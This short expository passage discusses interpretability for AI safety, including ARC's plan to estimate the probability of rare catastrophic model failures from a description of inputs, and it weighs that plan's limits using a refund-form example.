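Interpretability becomes useful when developers can define the inputs but there are too many to test. Compact proofs already provide guarantees over such sets of inputs for very small models. ARC, which proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, hopes to estimate the probability of rare failures in powerful ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as a model learns it and use that structure to improve a mathematical estimator of the model's behaviour. The estimator would calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from a description of the inputs, and developers could then train the model to reduce that probability.

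If this worked, it would avoid the main difficulty in Kaur's table, because researchers could estimate how often catastrophic failures would occur without observing one. But Winer presents it as a hope, and several parts of it are still research problems. The result would also be an estimate for the described inputs, not a proof about every input. If the refund form gained a free-text box, the developer could no longer run every possible form, and an estimate would be only as good as the description of what customers, including dishonest ones, might write.
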